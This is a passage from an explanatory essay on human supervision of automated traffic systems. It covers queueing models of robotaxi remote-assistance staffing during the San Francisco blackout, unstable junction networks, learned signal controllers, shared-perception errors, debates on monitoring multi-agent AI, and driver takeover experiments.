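- *N*, the number of vehicles on the road;
- *c*, the number of assistants on duty, any of whom can answer any vehicle;
- *Z*, the average number of minutes a vehicle drives between one answer and its next request;
- *S*, the average number of minutes an assistant needs to handle a request.

If no vehicle ever had to queue, each would complete a cycle of driving and being served in Z + S minutes, and the fleet would send N ÷ (Z + S) requests a minute. The assistants can answer at most c ÷ S requests a minute. The pool is *saturated*, meaning that everyone in it is busy and a queue remains, when the first figure exceeds the second. Rearranged, that happens when

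N > c(Z ÷ S + 1)

The right-hand side is the simple fan-out multiplied by the number of assistants. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives the same crossover point for terminals.

Past that point, adding vehicles doesn't add any moving vehicles. The assistants release c ÷ S cars a minute and each then drives for Z minutes, so about cZ ÷ S cars are moving at any time. The rest are stopped:

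stopped vehicles ≈ N − cZ ÷ S

This total includes the c vehicles that assistants are helping at that moment. Dividing the total by the number of answers per minute gives the average length of a stop.

For a given set of inputs, the formula gives a minimum, because requests bunch together by chance and some cars will queue even before the pool is saturated. The derivation also assumes that handling time stays the same however long the queue is, and there is reason to doubt that. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and in a saturated pool everyone is busy all the time.

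### A worked example

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. These figures are from February, two months after the San Francisco blackout, so the example describes a fleet of that size rather than the events of that night.

The other two inputs are guesses. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene, and all seven refused to answer. Denning and Buzen's *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models* presents a form of queueing theory in which an analyst can test each assumption against a real system. Outsiders can't do that for robotaxis without the companies' request logs.

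If a request takes one minute to handle and a car drives for an hour between requests on an ordinary day, a fleet of 3,000 cars, all on the road, sends 3,000 ÷ 61, or about 49, requests a minute. That keeps about 49 of the 70 assistants busy. All 70 would be busy if the fleet grew to 70 × 61 = 4,270 cars.

The reported figures do rule out some guesses. There are about 43 vehicles for each assistant, so the pool can keep up with the whole fleet only if a car drives at least 42 times as long as its request takes to handle. Had handling taken two minutes, with requests still an hour apart, the queue would never clear even on a quiet day. (The limit is looser if many of the cars are parked or charging.)

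In a blackout, a car meets one dark junction after another. Waymo has said that just over 800 of its cars were in the outage area at some point. Suppose that 800 are there at once and that each now asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. If all 70 assistants serve only these cars, the pool saturates at 70 × 11 = 770 cars. About 700 cars can keep moving while about 100 stand still, 70 being served and 30 queuing. The average stop lasts less than a minute and a half, so a city might hardly notice the delays.

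But the other 2,200 cars still need help. At one request an hour each, they occupy about 36 assistants and leave 34 for the outage. Those 34 can keep only 340 cars moving, so about 460 stop, and the average stop lengthens to between 13 and 14 minutes. Halving the number of assistants available for the outage makes the stops about nine times as long, because when every assistant is already busy, any loss of capacity adds directly to the wait.

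That calculation reserves 36 assistants for cars outside the outage area. If all 70 instead take requests in order of arrival, every car in the fleet waits the same ten to eleven minutes. About 410 cars then stand still in the outage area and about 330 in places that still have power. A shared pool is efficient on an ordinary day, but without a priority rule, an emergency in one city also delays cars in the others.

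The 800 cars entered the outage area over eleven hours, so assuming they were all there at once overstates the load. If only 400 were in the area at once and 2,600 were running normally elsewhere, about 130 would stop instead of 460. The example shows how a pool of assistants that is large enough on ordinary days could become too small within minutes, but it can't show how many cars stopped that December because there were too few assistants.

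### Why averages mislead

*Correlated demand* means many requests arriving together because one event affects many vehicles. Average demand doesn't show it. On the ordinary day, 49 of the 70 assistants are busy on average. If each car runs into trouble independently, the number of simultaneous requests has a standard deviation of about 7, the square root of 49. It would exceed 70 only about 0.2% of the time, so 70 assistants seem to be enough.

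Requests might instead arrive ten at a time, for example when a burst water main blocks ten cars. If the average stays at 49 a minute, the standard deviation rises to about 22. If each request also takes exactly one minute, more than 70 requests need attention at once about 12% of the time, although the assistants' average workload hasn't changed.

Larger batches cause longer waits. If 490 requests arrive together every ten minutes, 70 assistants need seven minutes to clear them, and the last cars wait six minutes before anyone looks at their requests. If 2,940 arrive together once an hour, the last cars wait 41 minutes. Both cases still average 49 requests a minute and leave the assistants idle 30% of the time. *Bounds on Performance* shows that a large enough batch will push waits past any proposed maximum, however low the average rate of requests.

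*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) develops a staffing method for this problem, but for a different kind of batch. In the scheme it studies, a car approaching a difficult spot sends its data ahead, software simulates many ways the scene might develop, and several people each choose a path for one of those versions. One car's request therefore becomes a batch of tasks, which is deliberately large because more versions give better protection against surprises.

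Their method looks for the smallest staff that keeps the chance of overload below a chosen limit, so the result depends on how overload is defined. A manager can require that at least one task in a new batch start immediately, which takes only one free person, or that all of them do, which takes enough free staff for the whole batch. The two standards are the same when requests arrive one at a time, but the second requires far more staff in a blackout, when many requests arrive at once. A company that promised "prompt" answers could then meet the first standard while hundreds of cars waited.

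Daw and colleagues show that when requests arrive in large batches, the queue behaves like water behind a dam, where the level jumps with each storm and then drains steadily. Planning a remote centre therefore requires knowing the size of the batches as well as the average number of requests. Daw and colleagues also concluded, from 2018 California reports of how often test cars needed a person, that a remote centre needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. The blackout example does not contradict that conclusion.

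Larger fleets also lose much of their staffing advantage when requests for help arrive in batches. When requests are independent, a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare assistants, because its cars tend to need help at different times. But if a single event affects a quarter of the fleet, doubling the fleet doubles the number of simultaneous requests, and the company needs twice as many spare assistants.

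In a blackout, the first dark junctions produce a burst of requests, and each car keeps meeting more dark junctions while the power stays off, so Z remains short. Stopped cars can then hold up others and cause further requests. Queueing theorists call such arrivals self-exciting, and Daw and colleagues distinguish them from bursts with an outside cause. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo told regulators a spike in requests had created a backlog, an explanation consistent with either mechanism.

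### What would shorten the queue

The example with 34 assistants and 800 cars makes it possible to compare remedies. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Cars stopped in the outage area | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 13.5 minutes |
| 20 extra assistants | 260 | 5 minutes |
| 39 extra assistants | 73 | 1 minute |
| Requests half as frequent | 120 | 3.5 minutes |
| Each answer applied to two cars | 120 | 2 minutes |
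| Half the cars withdrawn | 60 | 2 minutes |
| Cars pull over while they wait | 460, but fewer in the road | 13.5 minutes |

Each extra assistant gets ten more cars moving until the queue is gone, which takes 39 people, more than one and a half times the number on duty. At a hearing in San Francisco, city legislator Bilal Mahmood asked for a workforce that could grow in an emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reported. In the model, the extra people are already at their screens. If they take half an hour to log in, a long queue will form before they start, and they will need time to clear it. Keeping them permanently on duty avoids the delay, but most of them would have nothing to do on most days.

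Reducing the number of requests costs less. With 34 assistants, the queue disappears once cars drive about 23 minutes between requests instead of ten. According to *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*, the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment and was refining them to "match our current scale". But without these requests, a car relies on its software alone at a junction where the designers once wanted a person to check. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often assistants used to correct the software, which a queueing model does not measure.

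The gain may also be smaller than the table shows, because the easiest requests to eliminate are the ones people answer fastest. If a company removes half its requests and the remaining ones take two minutes each, Z and S both double, so their ratio is unchanged and the same 460 cars stop.

When forty cars need help at the same junction because its signals are out, answering them one by one wastes most of the assistants' time. In the example, each answer needs to cover only slightly more than two cars on average for the queue to disappear. A shared answer works for a fact that holds for every car, such as that the signals are dead and the junction should be treated as a four-way stop. It doesn't work for permission to cross now, because the gap in traffic that one car can use will have closed before the next car reaches it. Sharing answers also makes mistakes more dangerous, since a wrong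 instruction to a whole district affects every car there instead of just one.

Requests can't always be treated separately, either. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. In the pool model, a car is assumed to drive off once it has its answer. If another robotaxi is in its way, the assistant has used a minute and the car is still stuck. Answering in order of arrival is then a poor rule, and someone has to be able to see which car at the front is holding up the rest.

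Letting cars pull over while they wait changes none of the four numbers, so the queue of requests stays as long and passengers wait as long as before. It does reduce the number of cars blocking traffic. If three-quarters of the 460 cars could reach a kerb, about 115 would still be in the way, but most buses and fire engines could get past. The car's software has to pull over without requesting approval, since that would add another request to the queue. The car also needs somewhere to stop, and if it is in the middle of a junction, it may have to finish the crossing that is still awaiting confirmation to get there.

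## Whether a supervisor can follow what the parts do together

Even in a remote centre with enough assistants to answer every request at once, each assistant would be looking at only one car. A traffic centre with a status panel for every junction has a similar limitation. Watching all the parts is often enough to follow the whole, but not when the trouble lies in the timing between the parts, because no single panel displays it. Queueing theory has an example small enough to work by hand.

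### Two junctions that fail together

A diversion might take traffic through junction 1, then junction 2 twice, then junction 1 again. Cars travel in platoons (groups that cross on the same green light), and one platoon joins the route every minute. Each junction can serve only one stage of the route at a time.

A platoon needs 40 seconds of green at stage 2, its first pass through junction 2, and 40 seconds at stage 4, its last pass through junction 1. The other two stages take almost no time. Each junction therefore has 40 seconds of work per minute, a load of 67%, and an engineer checking either one would find plenty of spare capacity. Each junction gives priority to its slow stage, which also looks sensible.

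While junction 2 serves stage 2, it holds back the platoons waiting for stage 3, so nothing reaches stage 4. While junction 1 serves stage 4, it holds back new arrivals at stage 1, so nothing reaches stage 2. Once stage 2 or stage 4 has emptied, it stays empty until the other has finished. These two slow stages therefore never run at the same time, although they are at different junctions. Each platoon needs 40 seconds in each of them, or 80 seconds in all, and a new platoon arrives every 60 seconds. Together the two stages can handle 45 platoons an hour but receive 60, so the queue grows by an average of 15 an hour for as long as the diversion lasts.

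Suppose ten platoons are waiting for stage 2 at the start. The table gives the queues just after traffic moves from one junction to the other.

| Minute | Platoons at junction 1 | Platoons at junction 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 120 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 280 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The queue at junction 2 doubles with each round, and so does the length of the round. On junction 1's display, the approaches are clear for the first 20 minutes. Then 30 platoons arrive almost together, and the signal works through them without a pause. To the person watching, this looks like a surge from upstream that the junction handled well. Junction 2's display shows the same pattern at opposite times. Each junction serves its slow stage only half the time, so its measured workload is 50%, lower than the 67%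 in the plan. An alarm set at 90% would not sound even as the diversion became jammed.

Giving priority to stage 3 at junction 2 fixes the delay without extra capacity. Each platoon that finishes stage 2 then goes straight on to junction 1, and both junctions work at once. The ten waiting platoons clear in under seven minutes, during which about seven new ones arrive. Clearing those leaves between four and five waiting, and the queue keeps shrinking until it is gone. But because stage 3 takes almost no time, someone looking for the cause of the delay would have little reason to start there.

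Engineers call this the Lu–Kumar network, after two researchers who studied scheduling in factories, where a part may visit the same machine several times. *A Hierarchical Approach to Robust Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks* (2023) analyses a version in which the two stages at each station take one unit of time in total. The network passes the paper's stability test under any priorities if stages 2 and 4 together take less than one unit, but it can fail if they take more and both are given priority.

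A network can be unstable even without bad priorities. *A Numerical Approach to Stability of Multi-class Queueing Networks* (Leahu, Mandjes and Oprescu, 2016) describes a network of two stations and six stages that serves everything strictly in order of arrival. Both stations are 90% loaded, yet the queues grow without limit. A load below 100% at every station is necessary for stability, but it isn't sufficient when the same traffic returns to a station with different needs. Stability is guaranteed if the loads of all the stations add up to less than 100%, but no city could use this condition, because it requires an average load below 50% for two junctions and below 1% for a hundred. Since there is no general formula for the true limit, Leahu and colleagues estimate it by simulating the network at different arrival rates. A supervisor who has only the load figures from each junction cannot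 work out that limit.

Unlike in this example, few drivers on real streets pass the same junction twice, and drivers who see a queue may take another road. The example shows that every part can give healthy readings while the whole system fails, but it doesn't show how often a city's signals behave this way.

### A rule that keeps traffic lights stable

Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, found the same kind of failure in a simulation of ordinary two-way traffic. They connected two neighbouring junctions that each used a clearing policy, which keeps a light green until the queue on that street has gone. The policy is stable and optimal at a single junction of this type, but in the connected pair the queues grew without limit at inflows that each junction could handle alone. Each signal kept extending the green for a street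 whose queue had already cleared, while traffic that could have used the time was stuck at the other junction.

Lämmer and Helbing attribute the problem to loops. In any road network, traffic can travel from one junction to its neighbour and back, so when a signal releases a platoon, it affects when the neighbour will release one in return. Arrivals at each junction therefore depend partly on its own earlier signal timings, but its controller treats arrivals as given.

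Their remedy combines two rules. Under the optimizing rule, each approach to a junction gets a priority index:

priority = vehicles expected to pass ÷ (switching time + green time they need)

The approach with the highest index gets the green light. (Lämmer and Helbing also add a penalty for interrupting a street that will need another switch later.) This rule serves as many vehicles per second as it can, so it tends to neglect small streets. Suppose a two-lane main road releases one vehicle a second, a one-lane side street releases one every two seconds, and switching takes five seconds. Five vehicles waiting on the main road give it an index of 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. The side street's index stays below 0.5 however many vehicles wait there, because each one needs two more seconds of green time.

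The stabilizing rule deals with this. When the queue on an approach reaches a critical size, the controller puts that approach on a list and serves the list in order, ahead of everything else. An approach leaves the list when its queue clears or it reaches the maximum green time. When the list is empty, the optimizing rule takes over again.

The critical size shrinks as the wait gets longer. In one of their simulations, the desired interval between greens is 120 seconds and the maximum is 180. A side street with three arrivals a minute joins the list at six vehicles if the interval would be 120 seconds, at three if it would be 150, and at zero if it would be 180, so even a single car gets a green.

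Each rule did poorly alone. In a simulation of one junction, the optimizing rule lost control of the queues once traffic used more than about 60% of capacity, and the stabilizing rule always produced longer queues than an ordinary fixed cycle. Together they produced shorter queues than the fixed cycle at every level of traffic, and stabilized the two connected junctions that had failed under the clearing policy. The combination also outperformed fixed timing on a simulated grid of 81 junctions, but the fixed signals in that test were a weak baseline because their offsets between junctions were random, whereas a city's engineers would have coordinated them along the main roads.

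All these results come from simulation, using a model in which a queue at one junction can never block the exit from another, so they leave out the kind of blocking in the dark-junction example. Long queues on real streets would make things worse than in the model.

A traffic engineer has a small but important role in this scheme, which is to choose the controller's only two adjustable settings, the desired interval and the maximum, in advance. After that, software at each junction, which Lämmer and Helbing call a supervisory mechanism, detects and corrects long queues without information about the whole network.

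They also explain why a person could hardly do the job in real time. A controller can predict arrivals in detail for at most about twice the travel time between junctions, which is 30 to 40 seconds on a typical 300-metre street. Beyond that, the forecast depends on how neighbouring signals respond to this one. Total traffic is still fairly predictable, so an operator can expect a busy evening, but the software cannot predict which street will be blocked ten minutes after a change.

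### Signal controllers that learn

Lämmer and Helbing wrote their rules by hand. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, each junction has a software agent that learns its own rule. The agent tries different signal timings, usually in a traffic simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one, such as a higher score for a shorter queue. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices that led to higher rewards.

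The reward can reproduce the two-junction problem if it counts only a junction's own queues, because training then favours timings that clear those queues even if they make neighbouring junctions worse. Designers therefore often include the neighbours' queues in the reward or in the data each agent receives. They also commonly train all the agents together, using a program that sees the whole network, and then leave each agent to run on local data. When agents train together, each is learning to respond to neighbours whose behaviour is also changing, so a timing that worked earlier in the simulator may no longer work.

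A learned rule is harder for a supervisor to check than a written one. An engineer can read that a side street gets a green light when six vehicles are waiting and ask whether six is right. A trained network has no such rule to read, and its log might record only the queues it received and the green phase it selected. The log wouldn't show which queues would have led to a different phase, and retraining can change those. Supervisors would have to learn how the network behaves by watching it, and do so again after an update.

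Most published work on learned control has tested it in simulators. The adaptive systems that many cities have used for decades, such as SCOOT in Britain and SCATS in Australia, adjust signal timings with rules that engineers wrote, so their record on the street is not evidence of how agents that learn would perform there. Success in a simulator also depends on the road network chosen. Lämmer and Helbing complained in 2008 that many designers of decentralized signals tested them at isolated junctions or on one-way streets, where the dangerous loops do not arise. It is worth asking whether any learned controller was tested on a network where they can.

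A city that wants to try a learned agent can put written limits around it. A simple program can override the agent to end any red light that has lasted 180 seconds, and take over when a queue passes a critical length. The supervisor then needs to understand only the limits, not the agent. The dispute below is about how far this arrangement can be extended.

### When vehicles share what they detect

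Junctions affect one another through the cars they release, and vehicles can do so by sharing data. In *shared perception*, vehicles and roadside units (sensors with a radio, mounted on poles or signals) exchange what they have detected, so a car can react to a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. The same radio link can carry one sensor's mistake to every car in range.

Repetition can make the mistake look like confirmation. Suppose that car B's software puts the chance of a pedestrian behind the bus at 10%. A roadside unit then reports a pedestrian. Such a report is nine times as likely when a pedestrian is there as when nobody is, so the estimate rises to 50%. Car A has received the same report and passes it on with its own data. If car B counts this as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 90%, and a third copy from car C raises it to almost 99%, even though only one sensor has detected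 anything and it may have mistaken a shadow for a person.

An operator who opened the data from the three cars would see close agreement, which people normally find reassuring. Each car has combined its inputs as its designers intended. The error comes from how the message was passed between the cars, and the operator can see this only if each detection is labeled with the sensor that produced it. With those labels, car B can also discard the copies and return to 50%.

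Copied errors can also hide a real danger. If three cars relay a faulty unit's report that the road is clear, a system that follows the majority will overrule the one car that detects a pedestrian. Adding vehicles helps only if their reports come from their own sensors.

Researchers have mostly tested shared perception on simulated scenes and recorded sensor data. These tests can measure how often a fusion method misses a pedestrian, but they reveal little about how a remote assistant would interpret several cars being wrong at once. Recorded scenes also can't show how traffic reacts to a mistake, such as when a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there and the cars behind it have to respond.

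### Steering a swarm

Some researchers have studied people who command many robots as a group. In a *robot swarm*, each robot follows simple local rules, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbours and matching their direction. An operator steers the swarm by giving it a new heading or formation, but doesn't direct individual robots and could not follow them all.

Leaving a robot swarm alone for a while after a command can improve its performance, an effect that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh named *neglect benevolence*. The robots need time to settle, and a second command that reaches them too early can scatter the group or lengthen the journey to the new formation. The fan-out formula, by contrast, assumes that neglect makes a robot's performance worse.

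In a later laboratory task, a simulated swarm was moving into one shape and the operator had to choose when to redirect it to another. Participants learned to redirect it close to the best moment, and they did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging. This is encouraging, but the task had one swarm, one decision and a known best answer, and participants could practise.

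Traffic signals can produce a similar trap. Suppose an operator shifts a junction's timing by 40 seconds to match its neighbours, and the controller moves it by 10 seconds in each 90-second cycle to avoid sudden changes. The change takes six minutes, and queues may grow in the meantime. If the operator loses patience after three minutes and reverses it, the controller needs another three to restore the old timing. The junction has then spent six minutes out of step without anyone learning whether the new timing would have worked.

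Waiting is no safer as a general policy. In the two-junction example, the total queue falls between minutes 20 and 40, between minutes 80 and 120, and for 80 minutes after minute 200. An operator who had learned to let a disturbed system settle would take each fall as a sign of recovery. The operator needs to know how this particular system behaves after a disturbance to tell a swarm that is settling from a network that is failing, and a list of the system's parts and their current states doesn't include that information.

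### The argument over coordination transparency

Bohr, in *Coordination transparency*, an article in the journal *AI & Society*, draws a general conclusion from cases where software agents act on one another. Most proposals for oversight try to explain a single system's output to a person. Bohr calls it a category error to apply such tools to behaviour that arises between agents, and proposes to make their interactions visible instead. The proposal has four components:

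- interaction logging, a record of what passes between agents;
- live coordination monitoring, which watches for patterns in those exchanges as they happen;
- intervention hooks, points at which a person can change how the agents affect one another;
- boundary conditions, limits on what they may do together.

At the two junctions, the log would contain every platoon that one signal released and the other received. Live monitoring could compare when the slow stages ran and show that they never overlapped. That explains the whole failure, but it appears on neither junction's display. The place to intervene would be the priority rule at junction 2, and a boundary condition might cap the number of platoons on the diversion.

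Bohr's argument is conceptual, and the hardest part of applying it is deciding what to log and display. Signals affect one another through traffic as well as through messages, so a record of data exchanges alone would have missed the platoons. People disagree about what should be visible even when all the interaction takes place in software. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a study of early adopters who build systems from several cooperating language models, describes transparency in such systems as still under-defined. A complete log may also be too long to follow, as Passi and Singh found.

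The opposing view is that a supervisor doesn't need to follow the interactions, because a few measures of the whole network and firm limits on them are enough. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, argues in a blog post about AI agents in general that control means "having signals good enough to act on" and cannot mean access to every detail. He describes an experiment in which several agents worked for two weeks on a large software product. The system made no progress while every intermediate result had to pass a perfect check before work could continue. It started to progress when the agents could continue with imperfect results and repair them later.

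Infrastructure offers good support for the idea that a supervisor can follow what the parts do together without tracking each one. Grid operators can read the balance between generation and demand from the frequency of the alternating current, which falls when demand exceeds supply. They don't need to know which appliances are responsible. Lämmer and Helbing's stabilizing rule for traffic signals similarly uses queue lengths and waiting times, regardless of how the neighbouring junctions produced them.

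The example of the two junctions also partly supports this. Suppose the traffic centre sets an alarm for more than 50 platoons on the whole diversion. The alarm goes off at minute 70, even though nobody foresaw that the two priority rules would clash. It clears at minute 100, when the total dips, and returns at minute 130. A supervisor who doesn't dismiss the first alarm knows in time that something is wrong, but can't tell from the total what to change. The obvious response is to give more priority to the stage with the long queue, which wouldn't help because that stage already has full priority. The supervisor could still hold traffic back at the entrance, which is crude but works even if the cause is unknown.

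Supervisors who measure outcomes can therefore detect a problem even if nobody foresaw its cause, but they are much less likely to detect a kind of harm that nobody foresaw. The average queue can be short while the street outside a hospital is blocked. If a phantom pedestrian makes twenty cars brake, queue lengths may barely change even though the risk of a rear-end collision rises. Similarly, grid frequency can be normal while one power line is overloaded.

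Lämmer and Helbing encountered this when they adapted their method. They started from stabilizing rules used in factories and communication networks, where limiting the length of a queue was enough and it didn't matter how long a particular item waited. At a traffic light, a driver who has waited too long may run the red. Two cars on a side street would never have reached the queue limit, so the network could have looked stable while drivers ran red lights. Lämmer and Helbing set the maximum interval of 180 seconds because they foresaw this harm.

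In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion by philosophical argument. They hold that reviewing an AI agent's every action defeats the purpose of having the agent, while watching aggregate patterns is too coarse to catch harms that become recognizable only after they have built up. They would move much of the supervisor's work to before and after the operation. Beforehand, a person specifies rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the system must call for help. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises those specifications.

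This approach relies mainly on limits, as the opponents of coordination transparency would like, but it doesn't assume that the first version of those limits is good enough. Baum and colleagues also use a distinction from earlier philosophical work to explain how a system can meet every immediate demand and still fail. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to each reason to slow down, merge or yield and yet not serve the plan behind the trip. The robotaxis at the dark junction, each with a sound reason to wait, are another example. The paper is about AI agents in general and reports no trial, so it doesn't show how many failures a city would have to go through before its limits were good enough.

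Bohr's interaction log looks most useful for inspection afterwards, when nobody has to read it at the speed of traffic. An engineer can take a week to find out that two slow stages never overlapped, or that three cars reporting high confidence had copied one sensor, and can then add a measure to the live display that would have caught the problem. For the supervisor on shift, a short set of network measures with firm limits is more realistic, provided that some of them don't depend on a theory of what might go wrong. One example is the longest time any vehicle has stood still, though even that would not distinguish robotaxis waiting for an answer from robotaxis blocking one another, as some did in San Francisco.

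The log also has to cover every company and city agency involved, but the legal duties described earlier don't require anyone to compile such a log.

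## Experiments with one driver and one automated car

The driver of a partially automated car has the easiest supervisory job in road traffic. The driver watches only one vehicle, sees the road directly, can reach the wheel and brake, and has nobody else waiting for an answer. Difficulties that appear even in this job are unlikely to disappear when the supervisor is further away and responsible for more vehicles.

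Researchers have mostly used two kinds of experiment. In one, which corresponds to level 3 automation, the driver may read or play a game until the car issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a message. In the other, which corresponds to level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout, and the car often gives no warning when it misses something.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event on the road if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 sets of conditions was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 53 metres. Averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who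 had a 60-second countdown.

Many of the studies compared two conditions that differed in one respect, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate the effect of each change. The *time budget* in the table is the time from the request or event until the car would hit the obstacle or reach the limit of what it can handle.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
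| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
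| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five studies or fewer.

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing, as research on ordinary braking does, between how fast people can react and how fast they see a need to. A driver who has ten seconds can check the mirrors and sit up properly before touching the controls. A very short takeover time is therefore often a sign of an emergency. Several of the studies found that drivers under pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Because takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first movement, someone who swerves into an occupied lane after a second and a half has a better time than someone who looks first and changes lanes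 safely after four seconds.

Driving can also stay unsteady after that first movement. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, describes an earlier experiment in which people had to take over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle. They had looked further ahead than manual drivers, but after taking over they strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision. Drivers' gaze normally guides their hands, and automatic steering breaks that link.

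Averages also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Suppose 95 drivers out of 100 take over in 2.5 seconds and five take seven seconds. The average is still about 2.7 seconds, but with a time budget of six seconds those five crash. Published averages usually leave out people who never reacted, so the averages look better than they should. Most of the studies also tested the same people under several conditions, and practice makes people faster. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore warned against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

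### Attention over the length of a drive

At level 2, the driver has to notice hazards without a takeover request as a prompt to look up. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards on the road. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018).

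Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reported on a second simulator study, in which researchers at Texas Tech and Rice universities found a decline of up to 21% after 40 minutes. Both results fit the half-hour limit on effective watching that Bainbridge took from older laboratory work.

Psychologists disagree about why attention declines, and the cause affects what would help. Greenlee and colleagues' participants rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, which suggests that watching for rare events is tiring. If so, drivers need shorter spells of monitoring. Another hypothesis is that monitoring gives people so little to do that their arousal drops, in which case some extra stimulation should help. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, a 2024 study that recorded drivers' brain activity,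 offers some support for using messages during partially automated driving.

Looking away from the road for a while seems to do less harm than expected if the hazard is obvious. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave participants visual tasks of different lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they detected a hazard. How long participants had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. Glaser and colleagues concluded that a hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically.

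This is compatible with the 40-minute studies, because Glaser and colleagues' participants looked up at a fresh scene, while the drivers in the longer experiments had to keep searching. Pressing a button is also easier than driving in one way, since the person does not have to decide whether the car is already dealing with the hazard.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees in a modified 2016 Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track. The XC90 steered itself almost perfectly behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car about three seconds ahead.

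The researchers gave the first 30 drivers only brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Their car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not respond to the obstacle. All 76 received reminders if they looked away too long, and 60 of them also had half an hour of training, with videos, on what the car could not handle. These 60 were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle.

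Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with that rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers without it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to time when each driver first showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. The rule did not affect these timings.

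Interviews suggested that the drivers' expectations contributed to the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. One driver in the second of the three experiments was about to steer but held back, believing the car would go round the bag. In terms of Passi and Singh's list of needs, these drivers could see the obstacle, had full control of the car and had a little time, but they did not believe what they had learned about the car's limits, apparently because it had driven faultlessly for half an hour.

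The trust ratings are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust that the car would handle the obstacle at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided it. But drivers gave these ratings after the event, which weakens the evidence, because someone who had just hit a garbage bag had good reason to say that the car had seemed trustworthy.

#### What a gaze monitor would miss

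A camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road would not have flagged many of these drivers. In the second experiment, all five who crashed looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. Inattention still played some part, since about six of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment glanced away during those seconds.

Gaze over the whole drive may be more informative than gaze at one moment. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the drivers to develop an algorithm for predicting who would crash. Crashing was associated with looking at the road too little, responding slowly to reminders, and keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road. The last makes gaze monitors harder to design, because a fixed stare at the road is easy to mistake for perfect attention. The algorithm would also need to be tested on drivers whose data were not used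 to develop it.

The 28% figure is not an estimate of the crash rate on ordinary roads. The participants knew they were in an experiment, two staff members were in the car, there was no other traffic, and a garbage bag does not look very dangerous. Two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The experiments also had no group driving manually past the same obstacle, so they do not show how many crashes the automation added. They do show that a driver with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel may still not respond.

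### How drivers adapt to attention alarms

Carmakers nevertheless monitor drivers' eyes and hands, because a car cannot measure what its driver expects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to record how drivers behave under this monitoring in ordinary traffic.

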